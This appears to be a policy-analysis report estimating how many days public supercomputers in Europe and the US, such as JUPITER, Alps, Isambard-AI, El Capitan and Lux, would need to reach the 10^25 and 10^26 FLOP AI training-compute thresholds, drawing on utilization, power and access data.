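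*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists three main stages of extra training for the 70-billion-parameter model, totalling 2.0 trillion tokens. This training adds a little under 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines also count the compute used to train the starting weights, which brings the total to about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

The team also trained the model on longer and longer texts in four further steps, with 50 to 63 billion tokens in each. Attention takes much more compute at those lengths, but even a high estimate of it brings the total only to about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count, but they would have to add another 2 × 10^24, twice as much as the three main stages, to take the model over the European threshold. Apertus 1.5 is therefore almost certainly below the threshold, but not by much. The total is at the edge of the Commission's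 30% margin, but the Swiss estimate should be much more accurate than that, because the team knows the model's design and counted its tokens.

Xu and colleagues cut the larger model's training from a planned 4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion to free up machine time for the next Apertus project. The full 4 trillion would have brought the total to about 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, still short of 10^25. Training version 1.5 on another 5 trillion tokens would be enough to pass 10^25. EPFL plans regular updates over the coming years, and if the team keeps building on the same weights, the cumulative total could pass 10^25 without any single run coming near it.

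The second campaign ran more slowly than the first. Xu and colleagues report speeds of 713, 562 and 428 tokens per second per GPU on 2,048 GPUs for the three main stages, a fall from 33% to 20% of peak. The stages took 158, 463 and 113 hours. If they all used 2,048 GPUs, the average over those hours was about 17% of peak. That average is rough because the third stage finished sooner than its reported speed would allow, so part of it may have run faster or on more chips.

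Images and audio don't seem to have caused the slowdown. In the first stage of training the 8-billion-parameter model, each GPU processed 5,474 tokens per second, compared with 5,300 to 5,500 in text-only tests of the same size. Whatever the cause, an experienced team on a familiar machine fell well below the middle case, so 21% looks less pessimistic than it would based on the first Apertus run alone.

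The campaign also wasted some machine time for reasons unrelated to hardware. The team had to discard and repeat the first stage for the smaller model. Its data were scattered across personal directories, and the launch scripts had missed much of the English web text and all of the mathematics and code. The learning rate was also too high. A discarded run uses up a project's GPU-hours without bringing the finished model closer to a compute threshold.

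### Completed runs on other machines

Small jobs show how efficiently the chips can run when they spend little time communicating. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian language models trained on four H100s. The mid-sized models reached about 50% of peak. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, reached only about an eighth of peak because it gives the chips too little arithmetic to do for each token. On the GH200, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 39% to 42% of peak for models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters on 80 and 160 chips. The larger model trained on 500 billion tokens in 40 hours. So the GH200, which JUPITER and Alps use, can sustain the high case through a complete run, though at a fraction of the scale that 10^25 FLOP would need.

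A completed project on JUPITER itself was far slower. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) describes image models trained on microscope pictures of the human brain. The researchers used 64, 128 or 256 GH200s at a time, depending on model size, and a total of 315,973 GPU-hours for 9.42 × 10^22 FLOP. That is 83 teraFLOP/s per chip, or about 8% of peak. The models were far smaller than Apertus, and the researchers kept the batch at 2,048 images throughout, so each chip processed only eight images per step in the largest jobs. The result is a poor guide to how JUPITER would handle a large language model, but it shows how far utilization can fall when a project has priorities other than speed.

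In *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality*, Luukkonen and colleagues (2024) used 512 AMD MI250X GPUs on LUMI, the EU-backed supercomputer in Finland, to train a Finnish and English model with 34 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. They report about 174,000 tokens per second for the whole job, which is 18% of the chips' 16-bit peak by the formula 6 × parameters × tokens per second. They also report a speed of roughly 50 petaFLOP/s (5 × 10^16 FLOP/s), which would be 25% of peak. Including recomputed activations in the higher figure would produce a gap of about this size. This matters when comparing machines, because counting recomputation can make the same run look a third faster.

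Commercial results since Llama 3 vary widely. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s at about 39% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed. But it did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, which is faster, so an ordinary 16-bit run would have reached a lower percentage.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilization of 21% for steady pre-training on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or 18% on average when the slow period after each restart is included. The B300 version used for Beam has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 teraFLOP/s, so 21% is still 473 teraFLOP/s, about 50% more than each chip achieved in the Apertus run. Utilization is lower because newer chips do arithmetic so quickly that memory, the network and the software have trouble keeping them busy. If a public centre replaces its H100-class chips with newer ones, its utilization may therefore not stay at 32%.

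### Short scaling tests

Most published speeds for whole supercomputers come from scaling tests, in which researchers run a model for a small number of steps to measure its speed. Researchers can learn a good deal about communication between chips from these tests. They learn very little about stoppages, because the job doesn't have to run for months and they can repeat a test if a bad node spoils it.

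The US machine Frontier, like LUMI, uses AMD's MI250X. In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, Dash and colleagues (2023) searched for the best way to divide models of different sizes among Frontier's chips. They reached 38% of peak with 22 billion parameters, 36% with 175 billion and 32% with a trillion. Their scaling tests for the trillion-parameter model used up to 3,072 GPUs, a small part of the machine.

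Singh and colleagues (2024) tested their training software, AxoNN, at a much larger scale in *Democratizing AI*. Each MI250X contains two processors that software treats as separate GPUs. On 32,768 of these GPUs, a little under half of Frontier, AxoNN reached 1.38 exaFLOP/s, or 22% of peak. On 6,144 GH200s of Alps, it reached 1.42 exaFLOP/s, or 23%. It reached a much higher 49% of peak on 4,096 GPUs of Perlmutter, an American machine with older Nvidia A100 chips. An A100 has less than a third of the H100's 16-bit speed, so the network and memory can keep up with it more easily.

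Apertus later ran on Alps too, at 33% on 4,096 GPUs after months of repairs and tuning. AxoNN's job was 50% larger and used different software, so the repairs can't explain the whole gap between the two rates. Still, a team's rate in an early test may improve a good deal by the main run.

The largest example on Intel GPUs is from Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. *AERIS* (Hatanpää et al., 2025) describes training a weather model on about 60,000 of Aurora's GPUs at a sustained 10.2 exaFLOP/s. That is around 170 teraFLOP/s per GPU, or about a fifth of Intel's quoted 16-bit peak. Weather models and language models involve different calculations, so this is only a rough indication of how fast Aurora would train a language model.

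| Run or test | Chips | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| **Completed runs** | | |
| *Neurograf v1*, mid-sized models | 4 H100 | about 50% |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | 80–160 GH200 | 39–42% |
| Llama 3 405B | up to 16,384 H100 | 38–43% (35% over all GPU-hours) |
| DeepSeek-V3, partly 8-bit | 2,048 H800 | 39% |
| Apertus 70B, Alps | 2,048–4,096 GH200 | 32% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, Alps | 2,048 GH200 | 20–33% (about 17% over all hours) |
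| *Beam Model Technical Report* | B300 | 21% (18% with restarts) |
| Poro 34B, LUMI | 512 MI250X | 18% |
| *Samples, Sources, Space*, JUPITER | 64–256 GH200 | 8% |
| **Short tests** | | |
| AxoNN, Perlmutter | 4,096 A100 | 49% |
| Dash and colleagues, Frontier | up to 3,072 MI250X GPUs | 32–38% |
| AxoNN, Alps | 6,144 GH200 | 23% |
| AxoNN, Frontier | 32,768 half-MI250X | 22% |
| AERIS, Aurora | about 60,000 Intel GPUs | about 20% |

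All three tests on more than 5,000 public GPUs reached between 20% and 23%, even without the stoppages of a real run. Companies, including Meta, have reported much higher rates at that scale, but on their own clusters. *MegaScale*, a 2024 ByteDance paper, reports about 55% on 12,288 GPUs. For a job that fills most of a public machine, the low case therefore deserves at least as much weight as the middle one. To reach 40%, a public centre would have to match one of the best-funded engineering teams in the industry.

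## How long would JUPITER, Alps and Isambard-AI take?

JUPITER, Alps and Isambard-AI all use the Nvidia GH200, so nearly all the difference in their speed comes from how many chips they have. In the middle case, a job that used the whole machine would reach 10^25 FLOP in 16 days on JUPITER, 34 days on Alps and 69 days on Isambard-AI. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take ten times as long, or about five months on JUPITER, eleven months on Alps and almost two years on Isambard-AI.

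### Three machines built from one chip

JUPITER is at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a research centre in western Germany. EuroHPC JU paid half the cost, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each, according to Helmholtz's *JUPITER is Europe's fastest supercomputer*. Scientists use it for simulation and AI. It is the core of the JUPITER AI Factory, an EU-backed centre that gives start-ups and small firms free computing time. In November 2026, Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers* described it as still the most powerful machine in Europe.

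Sources differ slightly on how many chips JUPITER has. idw's press release *JUPITER AI Factory Collaborates with NVIDIA to Support Startups and SMEs* (2026) gives "around 24,000", while the slides by Herten and colleagues give 23,536. The lower number is almost certainly right. TOP500's *JUPITER Booster* page lists 4,801,344 cores, and the ranking counts 204 cores for each GH200 (72 in the CPU and 132 in the GPU), which gives exactly 23,536 chips. The round figure probably comes from the original plan, which Lockwood describes as roughly 6,000 nodes. Using 24,000 chips instead would shorten the time to reach 10^25 FLOP by only seven hours.

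Alps belongs to CSCS, a unit of ETH Zurich. ETH Zurich's *New research infrastructure* (2024) announced the inauguration of Alps in Lugano on 14 September 2024 and reported that it has 10,752 GH200s. CSCS's *A Research Infrastructure for science with extreme-scale data and computing needs* gives the same count, in 2,688 nodes, and describes Alps as a general-purpose machine open to researchers in Switzerland and abroad. CSCS divides it into virtual clusters for different users, including one that produces the national weather forecast and one for machine learning.

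CSCS also gives Alps's 16-bit speed as 10 exaFLOP/s. Multiplying 10,752 chips by 989 teraFLOP/s gives a similar 10.6 exaFLOP/s, so the CSCS figure doesn't rely on sparsity or 8-bit arithmetic. Alps has about 1,200 other accelerators, mostly older Nvidia chips or AMD ones. A training run would probably leave them out. They would add only a few percent to the peak speed, and combining different chips in one job is difficult because the faster ones have to wait for the slower ones.

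The University of Bristol hosts Isambard-AI and runs it through its Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS). The British government paid for it as part of the AI Research Resource, a programme that gives universities, companies and public bodies access to AI computing. Unlike JUPITER and Alps, it was intended for AI from the start. According to the university, the full system had its first regular users in August 2025.

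The university's count of 5,448 GH200s covers two systems. BriCS's *System Specifications* lists 168 chips in phase 1, which opened first, and 5,280 in phase 2. A single large run would use phase 2, so the estimates here count 5,280 chips. Using all 5,448 would cut the middle-case time to 10^25 FLOP from 69 days to 67.

All three machines give each GH200 a network connection of 200 gigabits per second. JUPITER uses Nvidia's InfiniBand network, while Alps and Isambard-AI use HPE's Slingshot. Dividing each machine's Linpack score by the number of chips in the benchmark run gives 42.5 teraFLOP/s for JUPITER, 41.8 for Alps and 43.0 for Isambard-AI, a spread of 3%. A large difference in cooling, power limits or faulty hardware would probably have shown up in these scores.

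### From chips to days

In the middle case, JUPITER's useful speed is 7.4 exaFLOP/s, or 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP per day, so it would reach 10^25 FLOP in 15.5 days. It would take 12.4 days in the high case, at 8.0 × 10^23 FLOP per day, and 23.7 days in the low case, at 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP per day.

In the middle case, JUPITER could train a model like Llama 3 8B in a little more than a day and repeat the main Apertus run in ten and a half days. Meta's largest Llama 3 model would take 59 days.

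The same calculation for all three machines gives the following times, in days, for a run that has every chip to itself:

| Machine | Chips | 10^25, high case | 10^25, middle | 10^25, low | 10^26, high case | 10^26, middle | 10^26, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 23,536 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 124 | 155 | 237 |
| Alps | 10,752 | 27 | 34 | 52 | 272 | 340 | 518 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,280 | 55 | 69 | 106 | 554 | 693 | 1,055 |

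All three machines could pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP within about three and a half months, even in the low case. A public body that controls one of them already has the hardware, so whether it reaches the threshold depends mainly on its priorities.

The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is much harder to reach. Only JUPITER gets there in well under a year in all three cases. Alps takes 340 days in the middle case, but only the low case allows for stoppages. Alps would need 378 days if the job were productive 90% of the time, as Meta's was. The run would take between one and a half and almost three years on Isambard-AI.

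Few teams would keep a single run going that long. If they stopped after 90 days, the middle-case totals would be 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP on JUPITER, 2.6 × 10^25 on Alps and 1.3 × 10^25 on Isambard-AI, all between the two thresholds. In the low case, Isambard-AI would reach only 8.5 × 10^24, below the European threshold of 10^25. Even if one job could use all 39,568 chips in the three machines, across three countries, without losing any speed, it would need 92 days to reach 10^26 in the middle case.

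Large AI companies have far more computing power than these public supercomputers. Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, reports that Anthropic has access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips through a deal to use a data centre in Tennessee. If all were H100-class, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 17 days in the middle case. JUPITER would need more than four years to reach 10^27 FLOP, which is EconoTimes's figure for today's leading models.

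### Which case fits which machine

The three machines probably wouldn't run equally efficiently, because utilization tends to fall as a job grows. Comparing them within a single column of the table assumes that they would. Isambard-AI has 5,280 chips, only 29% more than the 4,096 that trained Apertus at 32% of peak. A job on all of JUPITER would be almost six times the size of the Apertus job, and the short tests on more than 5,000 public GPUs reached only 20% to 23%.

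Isambard-AI also has more in common with Alps than JUPITER does. HPE built both Isambard-AI and Alps with the Slingshot network, so a team in Bristol could reuse many of the Swiss engineers' fixes. On JUPITER, the fixes for the GH200's memory and Nvidia's software should still help, but those for Slingshot would not.

If Isambard-AI reached the middle case and JUPITER only the low case, Isambard-AI would take 69 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and JUPITER would take 24. JUPITER would then be about three times as fast, although it has four and a half times as many chips. It would take about eight months to reach 10^26 FLOP, rather than about five.

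A team would also be unlikely to get every chip. Some are always faulty or under repair, and a long run needs spares. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that during the Apertus run, CSCS added nodes to the group reserved for large jobs so that a replacement was ready when one failed.

The Linpack runs indicate roughly how many chips an operator can use for one job. JUPITER's entry covers all 23,536. The core counts listed by TOP500 correspond to 10,400 chips for Alps, or 97% of the total, and 5,040 for Isambard-AI. With those numbers, the middle-case times to 10^25 FLOP would be 35 days on Alps and 73 on Isambard-AI. These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about utilization. However, the Isambard-AI benchmark run took only 58 minutes, according to Lockwood, so it doesn't show that an operator could keep the chips on one job for months.

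### How much electricity would a run use?

A given training run would use about the same amount of electricity on each of these machines, because the GPU-hours it takes and the power each chip draws vary little between them. A bigger machine draws more power but finishes sooner.

Operators measure power during the Linpack run. JUPITER drew 15.8 megawatts, or 671 watts per chip. Alps drew 685 watts per chip, measured by the strictest of the three methods that TOP500 accepts. The only available measurement for Isambard-AI is from phase 1. Data Center Dynamics' *UK's fastest supercomputer Isambard-AI comes online* gives a speed of 7.4 petaFLOP/s and an efficiency of 68.8 gigaFLOP/s per watt, which works out to about 640 watts for each of the 168 chips. The per-chip figures include a share of the power used by other equipment, such as the network.

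Linpack is a reasonable substitute for training here, because a GH200 training a language model also runs close to its power limit. On both Alps and Isambard-AI, the CPU and GPU in each GH200 share a 660-watt limit.

In the middle case, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes 8.8 million GPU-hours. At the measured power, that would use 5.9 gigawatt-hours (GWh) on JUPITER, 6.0 on Alps and 5.6 on Isambard-AI. Six GWh would supply 2,000 homes for a year if each used 3,000 kilowatt-hours. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 60 GWh.

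The high case needs less, about 4.7 GWh for 10^25 FLOP on JUPITER. The low case would need 9.0 GWh if the chips drew full power throughout, but that is probably too high because much of the extra time consists of stoppages, when idle chips use less power. Hernández-Cano and colleagues assumed an average of 560 watts per GPU when they estimated that 90 days of training Apertus on 4,096 GPUs would use 5 GWh. At that average, the low case would need 7.5 GWh.

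Cooling Isambard-AI at Bristol adds about 6% to the computer's own power consumption, because liquid carries the heat away and the system needs no fans. The university says an air-cooled supercomputer can need almost as much power for cooling as for the computer itself. Jülich plans to heat buildings on its campus with JUPITER's waste heat.

Electricity would also be a small part of a run's cost to the public. Isambard-AI cost £225 million. If it lasts five years, 69 days of its time are worth about £8.5 million. Electricity for those 69 days, including cooling, would cost about £1.2 million at 20 pence per kilowatt-hour. A ministry that allowed such a run would mostly be giving up machine time that other researchers could have used.

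### Upgrades and successors

The additions announced for JUPITER would barely change its training times. The JUPITER estimates above cover the GPUs in a part of the machine called the Booster. Jülich is adding a second part, the Cluster, for programs that run poorly on GPUs. The Next Platform's *Peeling The Covers Off Germany’s Exascale “Jupiter” Supercomputer* describes the Cluster as having more than 1,300 CPU-only nodes. Lockwood gives its expected Linpack speed as a little over 5 petaFLOP/s, about half a percent of the Booster's.

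JUPITER's other companion is JARVIS, a cloud platform for inference, or running models that are already trained. It might free some time on the Booster by taking over that work, but it wouldn't make a training run faster. Slides from Forschungszentrum Jülich also show possible future modules for quantum computing and neuromorphic chips, whose design imitates the brain. Neither would help train an ordinary language model.

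Alps had its original GH200s in mid-2026. CSCS's technical documentation still listed 2,688 GH200 nodes in July, so the training times for Alps do not change.

Britain has the largest plans of the three countries. In 2025 the government promised to expand the AI Research Resource to twenty times its size by 2030, with more than £1 billion of funding (Salmon 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). Isambard-AI provides most of the programme's current capacity. In the middle case, a single machine with twenty times Isambard-AI's 16-bit speed would reach 10^25 FLOP in 3.5 days and 10^26 FLOP in 35 days.

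That reading of the promise is optimistic. The programme already has sites in Bristol and Cambridge, and the government has also pledged a supercomputer in Edinburgh, so a single run is unlikely to get the whole twentyfold increase. The increase also depends on how the government measures size. Bristol advertises Isambard-AI by its 8-bit speed with sparsity. If the new machines' headline speeds are for 4-bit arithmetic, their 16-bit speed could rise much less than twentyfold.

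Britain's AI Hardware Plan of June 2026 includes £750 million of new funding for a national AI supercomputer, according to Astro Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026). At the price of Isambard-AI, that would buy about 18,000 GH200s, making a machine that approaches the size of JUPITER. In the middle case, it would take roughly 20 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and 200 days to reach 10^26. Newer chips should provide more compute for the money, so the real machine will probably be faster.

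A British team that wanted to reach 10^26 FLOP might therefore finish sooner by waiting for a faster machine. A run that started on Isambard-AI on 1 January 2027 would finish in late November 2028 in the middle case. A machine that could do the same run in 200 days would finish first if it opened by early May 2028.

The University of Bristol hopes to build a larger machine on a field opposite Isambard-AI. Olson reports that the university has secured ten times as much electrical power for the site but is still looking for funding. That could power about ten times as many GH200s, which would cut the middle-case time to 10^26 FLOP from 693 days to 69 if utilization stayed the same across more than 50,000 chips.

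## How long would El Capitan and other US government machines take?

Three supercomputers owned by the US Department of Energy, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, rank above JUPITER. They placed second, third and fourth in the November 2026 TOP500, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). In the middle case, El Capitan would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 8 days and 10^26 in 83, roughly half the time JUPITER would need. It is the hardest of the three for an outside team to use, because it is used for classified work on nuclear weapons. The department is now adding machines designed for AI, and the first, Lux, opened in November 2026.

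### The machines already running

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, has 44,544 AMD MI300As, according to LLNL's *Reference Systems*. Like Nvidia's GH200, the MI300A combines a CPU and a GPU. AMD lists its 16-bit peak as 980.6 teraFLOP/s, within 1% of the GH200's 989, so for this calculation El Capitan is much like JUPITER with 1.9 times as many chips. El Capitan's 16-bit peak is 43.7 exaFLOP/s, and at 32% of that it would do 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP per day.

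The chip count is slightly uncertain. Lockwood's *El Capitan* gives 11,136 nodes, which hold 44,544 chips at four per node, but Livermore lists 11,424 nodes for ordinary jobs. If all 11,424 hold four chips, the middle-case time to 10^25 FLOP is five hours shorter.

Tuolumne, El Capitan's unclassified counterpart at Livermore, has about 4,600 of the same chips, a tenth as many as El Capitan. Livermore entered one rack of each machine in the June 2024 TOP500, and both racks scored 19.65 petaFLOP/s, according to Newswise's *LLNL debuts trio of systems on new Top500 list* (2024), so El Capitan's per-chip figures should also hold for Tuolumne.

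Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has about 37,600 of AMD's older MI250X accelerators. Each has a 16-bit peak of 383 teraFLOP/s, for a total of 14.4 exaFLOP/s. Aurora, at Argonne in Illinois, has 10,624 nodes, according to HPCwire's *Argonne’s Aurora Supercomputer Breaks Exascale Barrier* (2024). Each node has six Intel GPUs with a quoted peak of about 840 teraFLOP/s per GPU, so Aurora's total is 53.5 exaFLOP/s, the highest of the four machines.

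These are the times in days for a run that uses every chip:

| Machine | 16-bit peak, exaFLOP/s | 10^25, high case | 10^25, middle | 10^25, low | 10^26, high case | 10^26, middle | 10^26, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 43.7 | 7 | 8 | 13 | 66 | 83 | 126 |
| Aurora | 53.5 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 54 | 68 | 103 |
| Frontier | 14.4 | 20 | 25 | 38 | 201 | 251 | 382 |
| Tuolumne | 4.5 | 64 | 80 | 122 | 640 | 800 | 1,220 |

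Frontier ranks above JUPITER in the TOP500 but would take 60% longer to reach either threshold. Its chips are strong in the 64-bit arithmetic that the ranking measures but comparatively weak in 16-bit arithmetic.

Lockwood gives El Capitan's power draw during the Linpack benchmark as 30 megawatts. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP in the middle case would take 6.0 GWh of electricity, about the same as the 5.9 GWh needed on JUPITER.

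### How much of that speed is realistic?

The table is optimistic for El Capitan and more so for Aurora. A training job is unlikely to run faster than HPL-MxP, the lower-precision version of Linpack. Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian trade report, gives the November scores, which can be set against the speeds that the three utilization cases assume (all in exaFLOP/s):

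| Machine | HPL-MxP score | High case | Middle case | Low case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 16.7 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| Aurora | 11.6 | 21.4 | 17.1 | 11.2 |
| Frontier | 11.4 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 3.0 |

On El Capitan, the high case is faster than the benchmark, and the middle case would require 84% of the benchmark speed. On Aurora, even the middle case is unachievable unless the benchmark run was badly tuned or left out much of the machine. Argonne's ordinary Linpack run in May 2024 used only 87% of the nodes, so some allowance for missing nodes is reasonable, but an allowance of that size is far too small to make the middle case achievable.

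For Aurora, the 10.2 exaFLOP/s that the AERIS weather model sustained is a better guide than either the peak or the benchmark. At that rate, Aurora would reach 10^25 FLOP in roughly 11 days and 10^26 in 113, not counting any stoppages.

There is no comparable training result for all of El Capitan. Its low case, 13 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and 126 days to reach 10^26, is the most sensible estimate, partly because of the software. Most teams that train large language models write and tune their programs for Nvidia chips first, so anyone using AMD chips has to adapt the programs and fix the remaining faults. The largest language-model test on Frontier reached 22% of peak. *Introducing El Capitan* (Science & Technology Review, 2024) describes how Livermore worked with its suppliers to prepare its applications well before the machine arrived, but the main ones are physics simulations, and tuning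 those does little to improve communication between chips during language-model training.

Reliability would matter more on El Capitan than on any machine considered so far. Its first top-ranked Linpack run lasted 1.75 hours, according to Lockwood, while a training run to 10^25 FLOP would last more than a week. If El Capitan's chips failed as often as Meta's did during the Llama 3 run, a job on all 44,544 chips would stop about every 70 minutes on average. At the failure rate seen on Alps, it would stop about every 22 minutes and spend much of its time restarting.

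Some of El Capitan's hardware would help. It has 696 storage units close to the nodes, eight in each cabinet, so a training job could save checkpoints without competing for the main file system, which was a problem on Alps. It also uses the Slingshot network, as Alps does. But the CPU and GPU cores of an MI300A share a single 128-gigabyte pool of memory, so the operating system could not use separate CPU memory for its file copies, which crowded training jobs out of GPU memory on the GH200.

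### Who may use them?

El Capitan is in Livermore's Secure Computing Facility and serves the Advanced Simulation and Computing programme, which builds computer models used in place of nuclear tests. HotHardware's *AMD And HPE Unveil El Capitan, World’s Most Powerful Supercomputer* says that Los Alamos and Sandia, the other two weapons laboratories, share the machine, and that it is also used for other nuclear security work and counterterrorism research. Universities and companies can't apply for time on it in the usual way. Even a cleared team would have to move its training data onto a classified system and get the finished model approved for release. The estimate of eight or 13 days therefore applies to the US government itself, if it decided to interrupt the weapons work.

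Tuolumne is unclassified and is the nearest open equivalent to El Capitan, but not everyone can apply to use it. Livermore runs it mainly for its own research and its collaborators. To reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, one project would need the entire machine for 80 days in the middle case or four months in the low case. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take more than two years.

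Frontier and Aurora are more accessible. Argonne opened Aurora to researchers around the world in January 2025 (insideHPC, *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers*, 2025). Scientists apply for time on both machines with a research proposal. OLCF (2025), the Oak Ridge facility that operates Frontier, describes an MIT team whose simulations of matter inside neutron stars ran nearly continuously for eight months. A run to 10^26 FLOP would take about as long in the middle case, but it would need all of Frontier, while the MIT team presumably used only part of it.

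Academics in the United States have another new option in Horizon, a machine at the University of Texas at Austin funded by the National Science Foundation. It opened to early users in November (Yarbrough, 2026, *Horizon Opens to Early Users*).

### Lux, the first of the new AI machines

In October 2025, the Energy Department announced four machines with a strong emphasis on AI: Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge, and Equinox and Solstice at Argonne. They became part of the Genesis Mission, a government programme to speed up science with AI that began in November 2025. Only Lux, Equinox and Solstice have published GPU counts. Their times, again in days, are:

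| Machine | GPUs | 10^25, high case | 10^25, middle | 10^25, low | 10^26, high case | 10^26, middle | 10^26, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux (running) | 4,000 | 29 | 36 | 55 | 289 | 362 | 551 |
| Equinox (not yet open) | 10,000 | 13 | 16 | 24 | 129 | 161 | 245 |
| Solstice (planned) | 100,000 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 13 | 16 | 24 |

Lux is now running, but later than planned. The Department of Energy (2025) promised it for early 2026. In July, StorageReview's *AMD’s Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* still described it as under construction, with projects due to start in October. Lux entered the TOP500 in 14th place on 16 November, and on 20 November Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that it was live.

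OLCF says Lux has more than 4,000 AMD MI355X GPUs and 20 exaFLOP/s of 8-bit training performance. The chip does 16-bit arithmetic at half its 8-bit rate, so Lux's 16-bit peak is about 10 exaFLOP/s, or 2.5 petaFLOP/s per GPU. *AMD Instinct MI355X Full Specs* lists a similar 2.52 petaFLOP/s without sparsity. Lux has almost the same 16-bit peak as Alps with well under half as many chips.

Lux has so few chips that a job using all of them would be about the size of the Apertus run and would avoid many of the problems of very large jobs. Each GPU also has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a copy of a big model fits on fewer of them. But each does two and a half times as much arithmetic as a GH200 with only twice the network bandwidth, so the network is more of a bottleneck. The run on Nvidia's similarly fast B300 reached only 21% of peak. For Lux, 55 days to 10^25 FLOP may therefore be a better estimate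 than 36.

Lux is unusual among government supercomputers because part of its computing time is for sale. OLCF counts 3.5 million node-hours a year, with eight GPUs per node, and half of them go to the Genesis Mission. AMD, which is paying for part of the machine, will use some of the other half for its own development and testing and offer some to public or private partners. These partners pay by the node-hour and can run jobs of any size up to nearly the full system.

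In the middle case, 10^25 FLOP takes about 434,000 node-hours on Lux, an eighth of the annual supply. A partner must commit to at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, which would provide 4 × 10^24 FLOP in the middle case or 2.6 × 10^24 in the low case. A company could reach the European threshold on a government-run machine by buying two and a half to four times the minimum, if AMD had that much time to offer. OLCF gives the example of a partner running 3,200 GPUs for 18 days.

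Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take 4.3 million node-hours in the middle case, more than Lux supplies to all its users in a year. At 40% utilization, a single run could just reach it in a year if it used every hour from both halves.

Genesis Mission scientists will have to split their half among many projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reports 297 projects in the programme's first year. If all of them used Lux equally, each would get about 5,900 node-hours a year, enough for 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP in the middle case. Some projects won't need Lux, so the others could get more.

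### Equinox and Solstice

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes Solstice as having 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and Equinox as having 10,000. At a 16-bit peak of 2.25 petaFLOP/s per GPU, Solstice would reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 16 days in the middle case. It could reach 10^27 FLOP, where EconoTimes puts today's leading models, in about 160 days. Equinox would be roughly as fast as JUPITER.

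These times assume that 100,000 GPUs work together as efficiently as a few thousand, which no public centre has yet achieved. The low case, 24 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, is a better guide for a first attempt, and is still far less time than any public machine running now would need.

At Nvidia's headline speed, the two machines would reach 10^26 FLOP much faster, in less than 13 hours. DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy’s Largest AI Supercomputer* reports a combined 2,200 exaFLOP/s of "AI performance", or 20 petaFLOP/s per GPU. That is almost nine times the 16-bit peak and can only refer to lower-precision arithmetic.

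Neither Equinox nor Solstice seems to be open to users in December 2026. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* reported that Equinox was due in the first half of 2026 but found no date for Solstice. In mid-2026, Argonne National Laboratory still described both as in the planning stages, and ALCF, the Argonne facility that runs Aurora, described them in *Genesis Mission* as in the early stages of development.

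*Energy Secretary and NVIDIA Exec Detail 'Genesis Mission'*, a reposted Nvidia blog post, is more optimistic and says that Equinox is "already coming online". Parts of it may well be installed. But Amir called Lux the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, on 20 November, so Equinox, which belongs to the same programme, has almost certainly missed its date by at least five months.

The same post lists a different chip for Solstice, Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin, and a total speed of 5,000 exaFLOP/s. That is 50 petaFLOP/s per GPU, two and a half times the earlier headline figure. The gain for an ordinary training run would probably be smaller, because 16-bit speeds have tended to rise more slowly than Nvidia's advertised low-precision speeds. If the change is real, the middle-case time to 10^26 FLOP would be between 6 and 16 days. Switching to a newer chip also makes an early opening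 less likely.

Access to the two machines is just as uncertain. DBTA describes them as a place for researchers to train frontier models for open science. That is closer to the runs the thresholds target than anything planned for El Capitan. But Nvidia and Oracle are partners as well as suppliers, and the announcements don't specify how much time outside scientists will get.

### Machines due later

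Discovery will succeed Frontier at Oak Ridge. StorageReview expects HPE to deliver it in 2028 with AMD's MI430X GPUs, and Electronics360 reports that it will open to users in 2029. The plans include the GPU model but not the number of GPUs, so any estimate of training time would be a guess.

The same is true of Doudna, a Dell machine with Vera Rubin chips for the department's computing centre in Berkeley, California. The department announced it in May 2025 and planned to have it running in late 2026. There is no sign yet that it has opened. If the centre follows its usual practice, Doudna will serve thousands of scientists doing unclassified research, and a project that used the whole machine would displace them.

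According to NNSA (2026), the Energy Department agency that looks after the nuclear stockpile, Los Alamos is also getting two Vera Rubin systems from HPE, called Mission and Vision. Both are still being planned.

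## How long would EU AI Factories and gigafactories take?

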